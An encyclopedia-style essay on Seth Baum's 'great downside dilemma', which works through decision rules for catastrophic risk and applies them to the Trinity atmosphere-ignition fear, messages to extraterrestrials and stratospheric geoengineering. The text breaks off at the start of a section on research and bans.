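# Seth Baum's great downside dilemma for risky emerging technologies

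## What the dilemma is and how it could be decided

The great downside dilemma is the choice of whether to use a technology that could greatly improve human life but might also end civilization. Humanity can use the technology and risk the catastrophe, or do without it and bear the consequences. Seth Baum, co-founder and director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, named the dilemma in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014) and asked how people should decide.

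Baum's paper began as a talk in Stockholm on 17 March 2014, at a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences meeting on emerging technologies and the future of humanity. The announcement, preserved in The Kurzweil Library's *Emerging technologies and the future of humanity* (2014), listed seven lecturers and warned against running "blindfolded at full speed" into unknown territory. The journal *Physica Scripta* then published a series of papers based on the talks, with an editorial by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), *Emerging technologies and the future of humanity*. Baum wrote his paper especially for scientists and engineers. He applied the dilemma to the first atomic bomb test, messages to extraterrestrials, stratospheric geoengineering and artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he wanted people to make decisions about them with civilization's long-term interests in mind.

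Most mentions of the paper by name seem to be notices rather than replies, and none of the notices below discusses its reasoning. A geoengineering mailing list circulated the abstract, and a website on carbon dioxide removal listed the paper in December 2014. The publisher's page for another paper in the series, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, shows Baum's as related content, but this isn't evidence that anyone used the argument. In a January 2015 blog post, Häggström called the three papers then in the collection excellent, though he was close to the work, since Baum thanks him for comments on the draft.

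### Russian roulette and the baseline

Baum opens with a game of Russian roulette, played with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver for a prize of a million dollars. He guesses that most of his readers would refuse to play, and says that he would too, because a life is worth more than that.

Baum then imagines a different player facing the same gun. This person is broke, has a chronic illness they cannot afford to cure, and may not have many years left. A million dollars might buy them health, extra years or basic comfort. If the money would help enough, Baum thinks the person might choose to play, since desperate circumstances can sometimes justify such a risk.

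The bullet is as likely as before, but the player's prospects without the game are different, including the chance of dying from something else. Whether one chance in six is too high depends on those prospects as well as on the gun. It also matters what the money buys, because some ways of deciding count only the chance of survival. A cure raises that chance, while comfort only makes life better for a player who survives.

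The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper defines a downside dilemma as any decision in which one option promises benefits but carries a risk of significant harm. A *great* downside dilemma is one faced by human civilization, in which success would greatly improve the human condition and failure would be a catastrophe so large that civilization could perish. The definition sets no limit on the probability of failure, so a one-in-a-million risk and a 50% risk both qualify. Because Baum writes "could perish", it also covers failures that civilization might survive.

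Baum calls the stakes literally astronomical. They include the roughly seven billion people alive when he wrote and all the generations that might follow. He considers it feasible for those generations to settle space if no great catastrophe intervenes, and the rest of the universe has vastly more room than Earth. Humans may also be the only intelligent civilization, in which case the choice would determine the success or failure of intelligent life in the entire universe.

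### Three decision rules

Baum asks how much civilization values the improvement, how large the risk is, and whether it is small enough. He then asks a harder question: "Can any risk of civilization perishing be small enough to justify taking the risk?" Different answers lead to different decision rules. Baum gives no formulas, but the ones below express three of these rules, reconstructed from his remarks.

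Let *p* be the chance that civilization perishes if it uses the technology, and *q* the chance that it perishes over the same period if it does not. The length of the period matters a lot, because a threat with a yearly chance of one in a thousand has about a 10% chance of occurring over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Let *Vs* be the value of surviving with the technology, *V0* the value of surviving without it, and zero the value if civilization perishes.

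**Expected value.** Under this rule people weight each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the larger total. They use the technology if

(1 − *p*)*Vs* > (1 − *q*)*V0*.

Solving for *p* gives the break-even risk, at which the two options are equally good:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)*V0*/*Vs*.

They use the technology below that figure and abstain above it. Baum comes close to this reasoning when he discusses AGI. He multiplies chances of survival by population sizes, but he asks, without answering, whether humanity should follow the result.

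Under the **survival-first** rule, people use the technology only if *p* < *q*, regardless of how pleasant life would be afterwards. Baum leans this way when he writes about geoengineering. He argues that if civilization could endure ordinary global warming but would collapse if the geoengineering failed, abstaining may be best, however painful the warming and however unlikely the failure. In that case *q* is close to zero, so almost any *p* is too high.

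Under a **risk ceiling**, people fix a limit in advance, say one in a thousand, and use the technology only if the risk *p* is below it. Baum names no such limit, but setting one would be a natural way to answer his question of whether a risk is "small enough".

All three rules require an estimate of *p*, which combines the risk from the technology itself, *t*, with the risk that remains from everything else after people adopt it, *r*. If a technology has a 10% chance of failing, and one failure in five would be fatal to civilization, *t* is 2%. If the two risks are treated as independent, *p* = 1 − (1 − *t*)(1 − *r*). For example, a civilization might have a 20% chance of perishing if it does nothing. A technology that adds a 5% risk of its own but halves the other dangers lowers the total to 14.5%, so a survival-first chooser would favor it. If the same technology leaves the other dangers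 unchanged, the total rises to 24%. A survival-first chooser can therefore accept a dangerous technology only when it removes more danger than it adds, however much wealth or comfort it would bring.

### The roulette game in numbers

The healthy player's case is the simplest. One bullet in six chambers makes *p* = 1/6, and for someone in no other danger *q* = 0. The expected-value rule favors playing only if (5/6)*Vs* is greater than *V0*, so the prize must make life more than 1.2 times as good. Baum's comfortable reader can refuse under this rule if a million dollars would improve their life by less than a fifth. Under the survival-first rule, the player refuses whatever the size of the prize, because 1/6 is greater than zero.

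Now suppose the player has an illness that will kill them with probability 1/2, and the prize pays for a complete cure. The bullet is then the only risk of death in playing, so *p* is still 1/6, while *q* is 1/2. Survival-first reasoning now favors playing. Expected value also favors it by a wide margin, since the player should accept even if life after the game were only a little more than 0.6 times as good as life without it.

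If the money cannot cure the illness, the player has to survive both the bullet and the disease. The chance of doing so is 5/6 × 1/2, or 5/12, so *p* is 7/12.

| Player and prize | *p* | *q* | Expected value | Survival first | Ceiling of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1/6 | 0 | Play if *Vs* > 1.2 *V0* | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ill, prize does not cure | 7/12 | 1/2 | Play if *Vs* > 1.2 *V0* | Refuse | Refuse |
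| Ill, prize cures | 1/6 | 1/2 | Play if *Vs* > 0.6 *V0* | Play | Refuse |

The middle row shows that desperation does not always give a player more reason to gamble. An incurable illness halves the value of both playing and refusing, so the required improvement stays at 1.2. Being close to death is a reason to gamble only if the gamble might extend the player's life. Poverty does strengthen the case for gambling, because it lowers *V0* and the same million dollars then multiplies the value of life by more.

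The first two rules can give different answers when there are more bullets. Suppose the prize cures the illness and also makes life twice as good. The break-even risk is then 1 − (1/2)(1/2), or 75%, so an expected-value player would accept four bullets out of six but refuse five. A survival-first player would accept at most two, because three bullets are exactly as dangerous as the disease.

### What the far future does to the sums

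A break-even risk of 75% sounds absurd for a whole civilization, largely because of Baum's astronomical stakes, which enter the formula through *Vs* and *V0*.

Suppose that the present century is worth 1 unit without some technology and 2 units with it, and that civilization would otherwise face no danger. Anyone who counts only this century gets a break-even risk of 50%. If we also count a later future worth 1,000 units, which civilization will enjoy either way if it survives, *V0* becomes 1,001, *Vs* becomes 1,002, and the break-even risk falls to about 0.1%. If *q* were 20%, it would be about 20.08%. As the later future grows, the break-even risk approaches *q*, and the expected-value rule becomes practically the same as the survival-first rule. Someone who shares Baum's view of future generations can therefore reach near-total refusal through ordinary cost-benefit reasoning.

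The result assumes that the technology improves only the near term. If it also doubled the value of everything later, the break-even risk would go back up to 50%. Disputes about a particular technology may therefore depend on whether humanity could reach the same long future without it, perhaps more slowly. Baum seems to think humanity could in the case of space settlement.

Baum accepts the argument for giving the far future such weight, but *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum 2015) reports evidence that many people do not. In one survey-based study he cites, people discounted lives saved a century from now at 8% a year. At that rate, one life saved today counts for as much as about 2,200 lives saved in a hundred years, and the 1,000 units in the example shrink to very little. Baum concludes that efforts against catastrophe should start with steps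 that people have other reasons to take. He adds that large sacrifices, such as giving up a technology, may be justifiable only by appeal to the far future.

*Democratising Risk* also raises a political objection. In it, Cremer and Kemp criticize the study of existential risk for what they call its techno-utopian approach. They argue that its most widely read works share one vision of the long-term future and that few people cite the alternatives. This criticism applies to the formula because whoever sets the value of the later future largely decides the answer. The person who sets that value in Russian roulette also bears the risk, but a few people may set it for everyone when the decision is about a technology. This is perhaps why Baum asks for decision procedures that include regulators and anyone else with concerns, as well as better estimates of risk.

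### Ceilings and bans

A ceiling avoids most of this arithmetic, and it has an intuitive basis. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) states that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that standard, a ceiling for the end of civilization should be far below the limits engineers accept for smaller accidents. But Price's safety principle is about which risks people may ignore, and a risk too large to ignore can still be worth taking after a full comparison. In the last row of the table, for example, the curable player who follows the 1% ceiling refuses such a risk and triples their chance of dying.

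Ceilings on risk face a deeper difficulty when a society makes many decisions. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) studies precaution as a rule for choosing between risky policies. Stefánsson observes that if any increase in catastrophic risk counts against a policy, a minute increase could outweigh any benefit. The survival-first rule, for example, would reject a cure for every disease if it added a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe. Most defenders of precaution want to allow some trade-offs, and Stefánsson considers two ways of doing so.

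One approach is to ignore *differences* in risk that are small enough. He proves that, given some modest further assumptions, this makes preferences circular. Suppose a planner compares a hundred policies in a row, each slightly more profitable than the last and 0.01 percentage points riskier. The planner ignores each small difference in risk and so prefers each policy to the one before it. Yet the last policy is almost one percentage point riskier than the first, and the planner may well prefer the first.

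The other way is to set a risk ceiling and overlook any risk below it. Preferences are then no longer circular, but Stefánsson shows that the planner can no longer judge policies one at a time and assume the verdicts hold for the whole package. Suppose a hundred technologies each carry an independent risk of one in two thousand. Each passes a ceiling of one in a thousand, but together they carry a risk of nearly 5%. To avoid this, the planner would have to assess together all the technologies that society will ever consider, which Stefánsson calls infeasible. He leaves open what to conclude from the proofs. Some readers will take them as a case against precautionary rules, while a defender of precaution can reject one of the conditions they rely on.

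A ceiling of zero, which would forbid any technology with any chance of ending civilization, could guide action only if doing nothing were free of risk. It is not, because war, disease and environmental damage all contribute to *q*. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, give the example of atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology for building objects atom by atom. It might cause a catastrophe, so precaution could mean discouraging research until its safety is clear. But it might also help to prevent other catastrophes, so precaution could equally mean encouraging the research. Applying a zero-risk ban to both options would forbid both, while applying it only to the new technology would favor leaving things as they are, however dangerous that may be.

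## Two past cases: the first atomic bomb test and messages to extraterrestrials

In Baum's two historical cases, people had to act before anyone could measure the risk. In July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb, although some of its physicists had feared the blast would ignite the atmosphere. In 1974 astronomers sent a radio message to distant stars without knowing who, if anyone, might receive it.

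### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a handful of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what such a bomb would do to the air. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but its heat might also fuse light nuclei, such as those of the nitrogen that makes up most of the air. Fusion releases energy too, so if it heated the surrounding nitrogen enough to fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

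J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that they talked at Compton's vacation home on a Michigan lake. Compton later wrote that they had agreed on the need for further experiments to rule out the danger. Meanwhile, the physicist Hans Bethe worked on the problem. Bethe said in a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, and Bethe credited Konopinski's calculations with settling it before the test.

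Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote the physicists' report that Baum quotes, LA-602, in 1946, the year after the test. Baum infers from its last line, which calls further work on the subject "highly desirable", that the risk gave the physicists some pause before they took it. But a line written in 1946 cannot show what anyone feared in July 1945. By 1946 Teller was thinking about much larger bombs, and the Navy was planning to explode an atomic bomb under water.

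### Why the air does not burn

LA-602 is still the clearest statement of the argument. A nuclear fire can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The three physicists estimated both rates and chose the more dangerous figure wherever they were unsure.

The physicists first estimated the energy gained from fusion. Nitrogen nuclei carry positive charges and repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless they collide at enormous speed. Nobody had measured how often they fuse. In their most pessimistic calculation, the physicists assumed that two nuclei fuse whenever they touch and that every fusion yields 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV, a unit of energy suited to single nuclei), the most they thought a common reaction could release.

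The loss comes mainly from electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these rays, so the energy escapes from the hot region.

The physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. It stayed above one at every temperature they considered, but it fell as the temperature rose. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes its lowest value as about 1.6, just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV. The physicists called this margin "disquieting", but 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at roughly one million degrees.

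The hot region would also have to be large, or the particles produced by fusion would escape before heating the air. LA-602 gives a required radius of 57 meters. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of bomb material, whereas Trinity's 20 kilotons came from the fission of roughly one kilogram. In an even larger fireball, the escaping light would collide with hot electrons and carry off more of their energy.

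Bethe made a separate argument based on stars, which contain the same common elements as air and water. Even at 20 million degrees, the temperature he gave for the center of an ordinary star, protons take millions of years to use up the carbon there, about 10^14 times slower than an explosion. He treated this only as supporting evidence because ideas about temperatures inside stars were theoretical.

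In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator that could measure the fusion of nitrogen nuclei. Wiescher and Langanke report that this fusion proved less likely than LA-602 had assumed. More than two thousand nuclear explosions have since taken place without igniting the atmosphere, including a Soviet one in 1961 with about 2,500 times the yield of Trinity.

### Three in a million

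The origin of the most famous number in this story is doubtful. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. According to the passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation then showed it to be slightly less. The figure has changed in retelling. Horgan gives one in three million, and a historian interviewed in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* gives three in ten million.

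Bethe rejected the figure but explained it in two different ways. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible. In 2000, through an intermediary answering an inquiry from the physicist Adrian Kent, he suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) points out that LA-602 contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Yet as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck's article, although it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. Kent concludes that Compton probably did give the figure.

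The figure of three in a million was probably the highest risk Compton thought acceptable, not a result of the physics. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance of killing everyone means roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Someone who counted only the living might have accepted that to avoid an invasion of Japan. But Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", which sounds more like putting human survival first and fits poorly with accepting any risk at all.

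Bethe said the physicists settled the question among themselves. According to a US government history published by OSTI, Enrico Fermi offered bets on the eve of the test on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy the world or only New Mexico. Bethe said Fermi was joking to relieve the tension. He said his own worry that morning was whether a part he had helped design would work.

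The Trinity case fits Baum's dilemma best in the summer of 1942, when the concern that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere was new and Germany might have been building a bomb of its own. By July 1945, Germany had surrendered and the theorists who had studied ignition considered it ruled out. Anyone who still thought ignition was a real possibility had good reason to wait for measurements before testing, since Japan was close to defeat and did not threaten the survival of civilization.

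### How small is small enough?

Kent asked how small a chance of catastrophe is acceptable, a question Compton seems to have answered by instinct. Around 2000, some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might create a hypothetical form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists argued from astronomical observations that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this limit safe and stringent.

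Kent multiplied the upper limit on the risk by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the limit alone could not justify running it. He added that the true risk might well be zero, and that the collider's defenders also had theoretical arguments that he did not dispute.

He then looked for a stricter standard in existing policy. British rules on nuclear waste did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. Killing everyone on Earth is about a billion times worse, counting deaths alone. If the acceptable probability shrinks in proportion, it becomes

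10^-6 ÷ 10^9 = 10^-15 per year,

or one in a million billion. Kent also made a rough estimate of future lives. Ten billion people living for a hundred years each, over the billion years he allows the Earth, come to 10^17 lives. That is ten million times as many as are alive at once, and it lowers the limit to 10^-22 per year.

Critics can object that these limits leave out the benefits of taking the risk. Kent concedes that a discovery might save many future lives, but replies that a benefit can only justify a risk, not make it negligible. Others argue that an experiment is not worth worrying about if it is safer than natural hazards, such as an asteroid strike large enough to threaten humanity, which may have a chance of about one in a billion per year. Kent answers that an industry could not excuse 10,000 extra deaths a year by pointing out how many people die anyway. His answer seems right,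 because the asteroid threatens people whether or not they run the experiment, so it gives them no reason to run it.

The larger difficulty with a limit of 10^-15 is that a calculation alone cannot show that the limit has been met, because the calculation may be wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and the designers had assumed that one of them, lithium-7, would stay inert. Instead it produced tritium, which fed the explosion. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and killed some, though the number of deaths is disputed.

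Suppose one in a thousand careful safety calculations contains a serious error, and one in a thousand of those errors hides a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then one in a million, however small the calculated risk. That is a billion times Kent's limit and close to Compton's.

Castle Bravo does not discredit LA-602, however. The bomb's designers wanted a best estimate of the yield, so neglecting one reaction was enough to make it wrong. LA-602 calculated an upper limit and exaggerated the danger at each uncertain step, so only an enormous mistake would have mattered at the temperatures a bomb could reach. Bethe's argument from the stars provided a partly independent check. Kent recommends agreeing on acceptable limits beforehand, doing the research well before the experiment, and involving experts who have no stake in it.

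### Messages to extraterrestrials

No such calculation is available for messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence (METI). In 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake and his colleagues used the radio telescope at Arecibo, Puerto Rico, to send a message about human physiology and astronomy to a cluster of stars 25,000 light years away. No answer can arrive for almost 50,000 years. Soviet scientists had sent a Morse code message towards Venus in 1962, but Baum considers that one as harmless as ordinary radar astronomy.

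Some people expect extraterrestrials to share scientific knowledge or even solve humanity's problems, while others expect them to enslave or kill us. There may also be no extraterrestrials, or none who care to reply. Baum calls the dilemma unresolved because humanity has never met another civilization, so it has almost no basis for choosing between these expectations. He assumes that messaging is less likely to cause a catastrophe than geoengineering or AGI, but admits this is debatable.

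In an earlier study, from 2013, Jacob Haqq-Misra, Michael Busch, Sanjoy Som and Baum compared deliberate messages to extraterrestrials with the radio signals that Earth already leaks into space. They found that the messages sent up to then were harder to detect than the leakage, but left open whether anyone should attempt longer and more powerful ones. Baum discloses that Lone Signal, a project that began transmitting messages that year, paid him to contribute to an analysis of its risks. The analysis found no significant risk, because the signal from the transmitter then in use did not exceed the leakage from radio and television.

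The finding suits its funder, so it deserves extra scrutiny, but the reasoning is sound within its limits. A message that makes Earth no easier to find adds almost nothing to a risk humanity already faces. The conclusion does not apply to a stronger transmitter. A large dish concentrates its power in a narrow beam, and with a hundred times the effective power, a receiver inside the beam can detect the signal from ten times as far away.

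David Brin, a scientist and science fiction writer, argues for restraint partly on the grounds that ordinary radio leakage fades quickly with distance, so a powerful beam could reveal Earth to listeners who would otherwise miss it. He thinks nobody should send one before a wide international discussion. Supporters of METI, such as Douglas Vakoch, reply that any civilization able to cross interstellar space and harm us could probably detect us already. The Russian radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev added that if every civilization only listens, none will hear anything.

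The reply that Earth's radio leakage is already detectable weakens the case for METI as well as the case against it. If dangerous civilizations can already detect Earth, friendly ones with the same abilities can too, so a message does less to attract their help. It might still show them that humans want to talk.

The transmissions have continued. In 2017 and 2018, organizers working with Vakoch's group sent messages from Norway to a planet about 12 light years away, so a reply could arrive in the early 2040s. In 2022, Jonathan Jiang and colleagues proposed an updated Arecibo message. In May 2025, the European Space Agency sent the *Blue Danube* waltz towards the Voyager 1 spacecraft to mark an anniversary. The best-known rules are in a voluntary declaration that the International Academy of Astronautics adopted in 1989 and revised in 2010. Under the declaration, people should not answer a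 detected signal without international consultation, but it does not cover first messages.

Messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) technically meets Baum's definition of a great downside dilemma, since contact might greatly improve human life or end civilization. It fits his opening example less well, because the sick gambler suffers by refusing to play, while humanity can send no messages and go on as before. It can also keep listening and decide to transmit later if it learns something reassuring. Supporters of METI can answer that extraterrestrial advice might save humanity from some other danger, which would make silence harmful, but they have no evidence that extraterrestrials would offer such advice.

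If a message to extraterrestrials is equally likely to bring help or destruction, the expected-value rule favors sending it only if the help would more than double the value of humanity's whole future. Anyone who expects a long and good future without extraterrestrials should therefore not send one, unless they have reason to think help is much more likely than harm.

But one person's restraint doesn't prevent others from sending a message, and anyone with a strong transmitter can take that risk for everybody. If twenty groups could send a powerful message, and each independently had a 5% chance of concluding that it is safe, the chance that at least one would transmit is 64%. The most optimistic group makes the decision, even if the other nineteen are right. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, and they recommend that such groups give weight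 to what the others think. A few physicists also took a risk on everyone's behalf in 1945, but very few governments could have built a bomb, and the physicists could check one another's calculations.

Physicists were able to answer whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe could point to stars made of the same elements as air, Oak Ridge could measure the reaction, and the result of each explosion was clear within seconds. By contrast, no one has observed contact between two civilizations. The silence since the Arecibo message was sent in 1974 is not evidence that METI is safe, because the message has covered only about 0.2% of the distance to its target.

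## Cooling the Earth with particles, and technologies without the dilemma

Stratospheric geoengineering would cool the planet by adding a thin layer of reflective particles to the stratosphere, the calm air above the weather. People lose little by not sending messages to the stars, but if they refuse to cool the planet, they must live with the warming. Their choice is therefore closer to that of the sick gambler in the roulette game. Baum thought the technique feasible, effective and affordable, but he also thought its risks might exceed those of global warming.

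### How the particles cool the Earth

In the usual plan, high-flying jets release sulfur dioxide, which turns into sulfate droplets that scatter a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions do the same. Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, put about 18 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991 and cooled the world by roughly half a degree for a year or two.

According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), keeping the Earth 1°C cooler would take 8 to 16 million tonnes a year. A single large country could afford a very large program even at the highest cost estimates then available to Parker and Irvine (2018), who used them in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*. Those estimates were $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year in running costs.

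The particles don't remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming, so the oceans keep absorbing it and becoming more acidic, which harms marine life. Rainfall also changes, because sunlight drives evaporation. According to the Royal Society, dimming the sun reduces average rainfall more than achieving the same cooling by cutting greenhouse gases. Releasing particles only near the equator or in one hemisphere could shift the tropical rains. Climate models cannot yet reliably predict which regions would suffer.

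### What happens when the injections stop

The particles fall out of the stratosphere, so the jets have to keep replacing them. If the flights stop, the greenhouse gases are still there, and the warming that the particles were offsetting returns.

According to Parker and Irvine, the amount of sulfate shrinks exponentially with a time constant of about a year, so about 92% remains after a month, half after eight months and 37% after a year. Baum wrote that particles cycle out over five or ten years, which sounds much slower. The figures conflict less if he meant the time until nearly all the particles have gone, since less than 1% would remain after five years, but most of the cooling layer disappears well before then.

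Temperature lags because the oceans warm slowly. The Royal Society expects at least half of the hidden warming to appear within a decade. Stopping a program that hid 2°C of warming would therefore raise temperatures by at least 1°C in ten years, about twice the fastest rate that models project under very high emissions. Wildlife would struggle to keep up. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*, a 2026 explainer, cites a study in which species would have to migrate almost three times as fast as under moderate warming to stay in a suitable climate.

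A halt is dangerous only if the program was masking a lot of warming, stopped suddenly and stayed off. The Royal Society puts the threshold at about 0.4°C of masked warming, above which temperatures would rise faster after a halt than they have in recent decades. A large program that paused for a year would lose about a fifth of its cooling, which would soon recover once flights resumed. People could also end a program safely by phasing it out slowly. Parker and Irvine calculate that a phase-out that limits the added warming to 0.2°C per decade would take 50 years for each degree masked.

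### The double catastrophe

Baum thinks that under normal conditions only incompetent or malicious people would stop a large program, because the consequences would be so bad. But he worries that a disaster could leave nobody able to continue it. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) works through such a case.

In their scenario, emissions stay high and a broad coalition of countries uses particles to mask more and more warming. Then a pandemic or a nuclear war kills a large part of humanity and ends the flights that release them. The disaster would have to be worse than the Second World War, or than the First World War and the 1918 influenza combined, because those left major industrial countries still functioning.

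The survivors live mainly in isolated farming communities. When their fertilizer and fuel run out, they return to manual labor and their harvests shrink. This alone might be bearable, since people have lived that way for most of history, but the temperature is now rising by about 2°C per decade. Farmers no longer know which crops will suit the coming season, and the scientists who might have told them are gone. Even farmers who guess correctly may not have the right seeds, and in the worst case no existing crop survives.

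A nuclear war would add a cold spell, because smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight. As the smoke and the sulfate cleared together, the survivors would go from sudden cold to rapid heating.

Baum and colleagues call this an exploratory sketch. They cannot rule out extinction, though they do not predict it. They also concede that geoengineering might help people survive the first disaster, since a society spared decades of heat could be stronger when the disaster struck.

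They then reduce the decision to a comparison of two dangers. In simplified form, let *w* be the chance that ordinary warming permanently destroys civilization. Let *h* be the chance that some other disaster, one that civilization could have survived, stops the injections for good. Let *k* be the chance that the halt then finishes civilization off. If successful geoengineering is itself nearly harmless, it improves the odds of survival only when

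*w* > *h* × *k*.

### How likely is a halt?

Baum argues that a double catastrophe may be quite likely over the life of the project. He cites an analysis that puts the chance of nuclear war at 0.1% to 1% a year, and concludes that war is virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years. If the yearly chance *a* stays constant, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*.

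| Yearly chance of nuclear war | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Baum's phrase "virtually certain" is accurate after several centuries at the higher rate, but at the lower rate the chance takes about 4,600 years to reach 99%.

So a lot depends on how long the injections last. Baum assumes centuries or millennia, because carbon dioxide stays in the air that long. Removing the gas could let people stop earlier, though probably still not soon. According to a summary of the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification*, even a program meant only to trim a temporary peak in temperature might have to run for more than 100 years.

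Nuclear war is also only a rough stand-in for a halt. A limited war might leave other countries able to keep flying, and events other than war could cause a halt. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, consider a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859, which could disable power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics around the world. Published estimates of the chance of such a storm in the next decade or so run from 0.46% to 20.3%.

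Suppose that one nuclear war in five stops the injections for years, and that one such halt in ten destroys a civilization that would have survived the war. Both fractions are guesses. Over a century, the chance of such a halt, *h*, is then about 2% to 13%, and the chance that it destroys civilization, *h* × *k*, is about 0.2% to 1.3%. That risk is serious, but on these numbers a double catastrophe within a century is unlikely.

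### Can people guard against it?

Parker and Irvine think earlier writers exaggerated the danger of a halt because they studied how bad it would be and neglected how it might happen. A large program would use hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, so a terrorist attack or an earthquake would be unlikely to stop them all. If one did, the world would have months to repair the system or send up spare planes. Any capable country could take over, so opponents could not end the program unless they could force everyone else to stop.

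A lack of money would rarely stop the program. Parker and Irvine calculate that world output would have to fall by more than 90% before the program cost the twenty largest economies over 1% of their remaining output. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. They accept that a global nuclear war or an unprecedented pandemic could still end the flights, and they call the 2013 analysis of that case compelling. But they add that such a disaster would also disrupt farming and medicine, which people depend on just as heavily.

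Tang and Kemp reply that governments don't always do what they can afford to do. During the COVID-19 pandemic, three billion extra vaccine doses would have brought an estimated $17.4 trillion in benefits for at most $120 billion, yet production stayed far too low. After a nuclear war, governments would be trying to feed people and might not trust each other enough to run a joint program. Spare planes would not help much if a solar storm had damaged their electronics too.

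Tang and Kemp also object that the reassuring studies assume modest cooling and good cooperation. They expect countries to turn to geoengineering when warming is severe and politics is fragmented, which is when halting it would be most dangerous.

This reply is strongest for the disasters that matter most to Baum. Backup planes deal well with sabotage, local wars and ordinary recessions, but those were never likely to end civilization. The global catastrophe that Parker and Irvine set aside remains a risk, so their safeguards reduce *h* a good deal but not to zero.

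### Whether to abstain

Baum argues for abstaining from geoengineering however unlikely a halt is. Under the survival-first rule, that argument holds only if *w* is zero. If ordinary warming could also destroy civilization, the right choice depends on how likely a halt is. For example, if *w* is 1% and *h* × *k* is 0.2%, refusing geoengineering is more dangerous than using it.

Baum gives reasons to doubt that *w* is zero. Farming and civilization arose in the stable climate of the last 10,000 years, and warming may take the Earth well outside it. He also points to the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity and is measured with a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Above 35°C, sweat cannot cool the body, and people without air conditioning eventually die. Baum wrote that the Earth never exceeds this limit at present, but that severe warming could push much of the land past it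 at times.

Later research makes the heat look more dangerous. In 2020, Colin Raymond and colleagues reported that weather stations in Pakistan and around the Persian Gulf had already recorded wet-bulb temperatures of 35°C for short periods. In 2022, researchers at Pennsylvania State University put young, healthy volunteers in a heated chamber and found that in humid air their bodies began to overheat at wet-bulb temperatures of about 30 to 31°C. Such heat could kill very large numbers of people, but civilization could continue in cooler regions.

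Halstead (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, gives a range from below 1% to 3.5% for the environmental risk that climate change poses to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. He calls even this arguable and considers the danger of halting the injections overstated. In *Climate change, geoengineering, and existential risk*, an online discussion of the paper, he responds to the worry that the particles might have an unforeseen disastrous effect. He notes that the Pinatubo eruption set off no runaway change and that scientists are at least as unsure how the climate will respond to record levels of carbon dioxide.

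Halstead worries more about war. Countries would have to agree on the world's temperature for decades, and victims of a drought might blame the program whether or not it was responsible. He ends with only a tentative case for research, which would start with security and governance.

Tang and Kemp decline to say whether geoengineering is worse than climate change. They conclude that its worst outcomes are worse, because a severe halt to it would hit people already in a catastrophe, but that its more likely outcomes are milder. Someone who compares only worst cases would therefore reject heavy use of geoengineering, but comparing the total chances of destruction requires good estimates of *w*, *h* and *k*, which nobody has. In 2014, Baum thought there was no good answer yet.

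### Research, companies and bans

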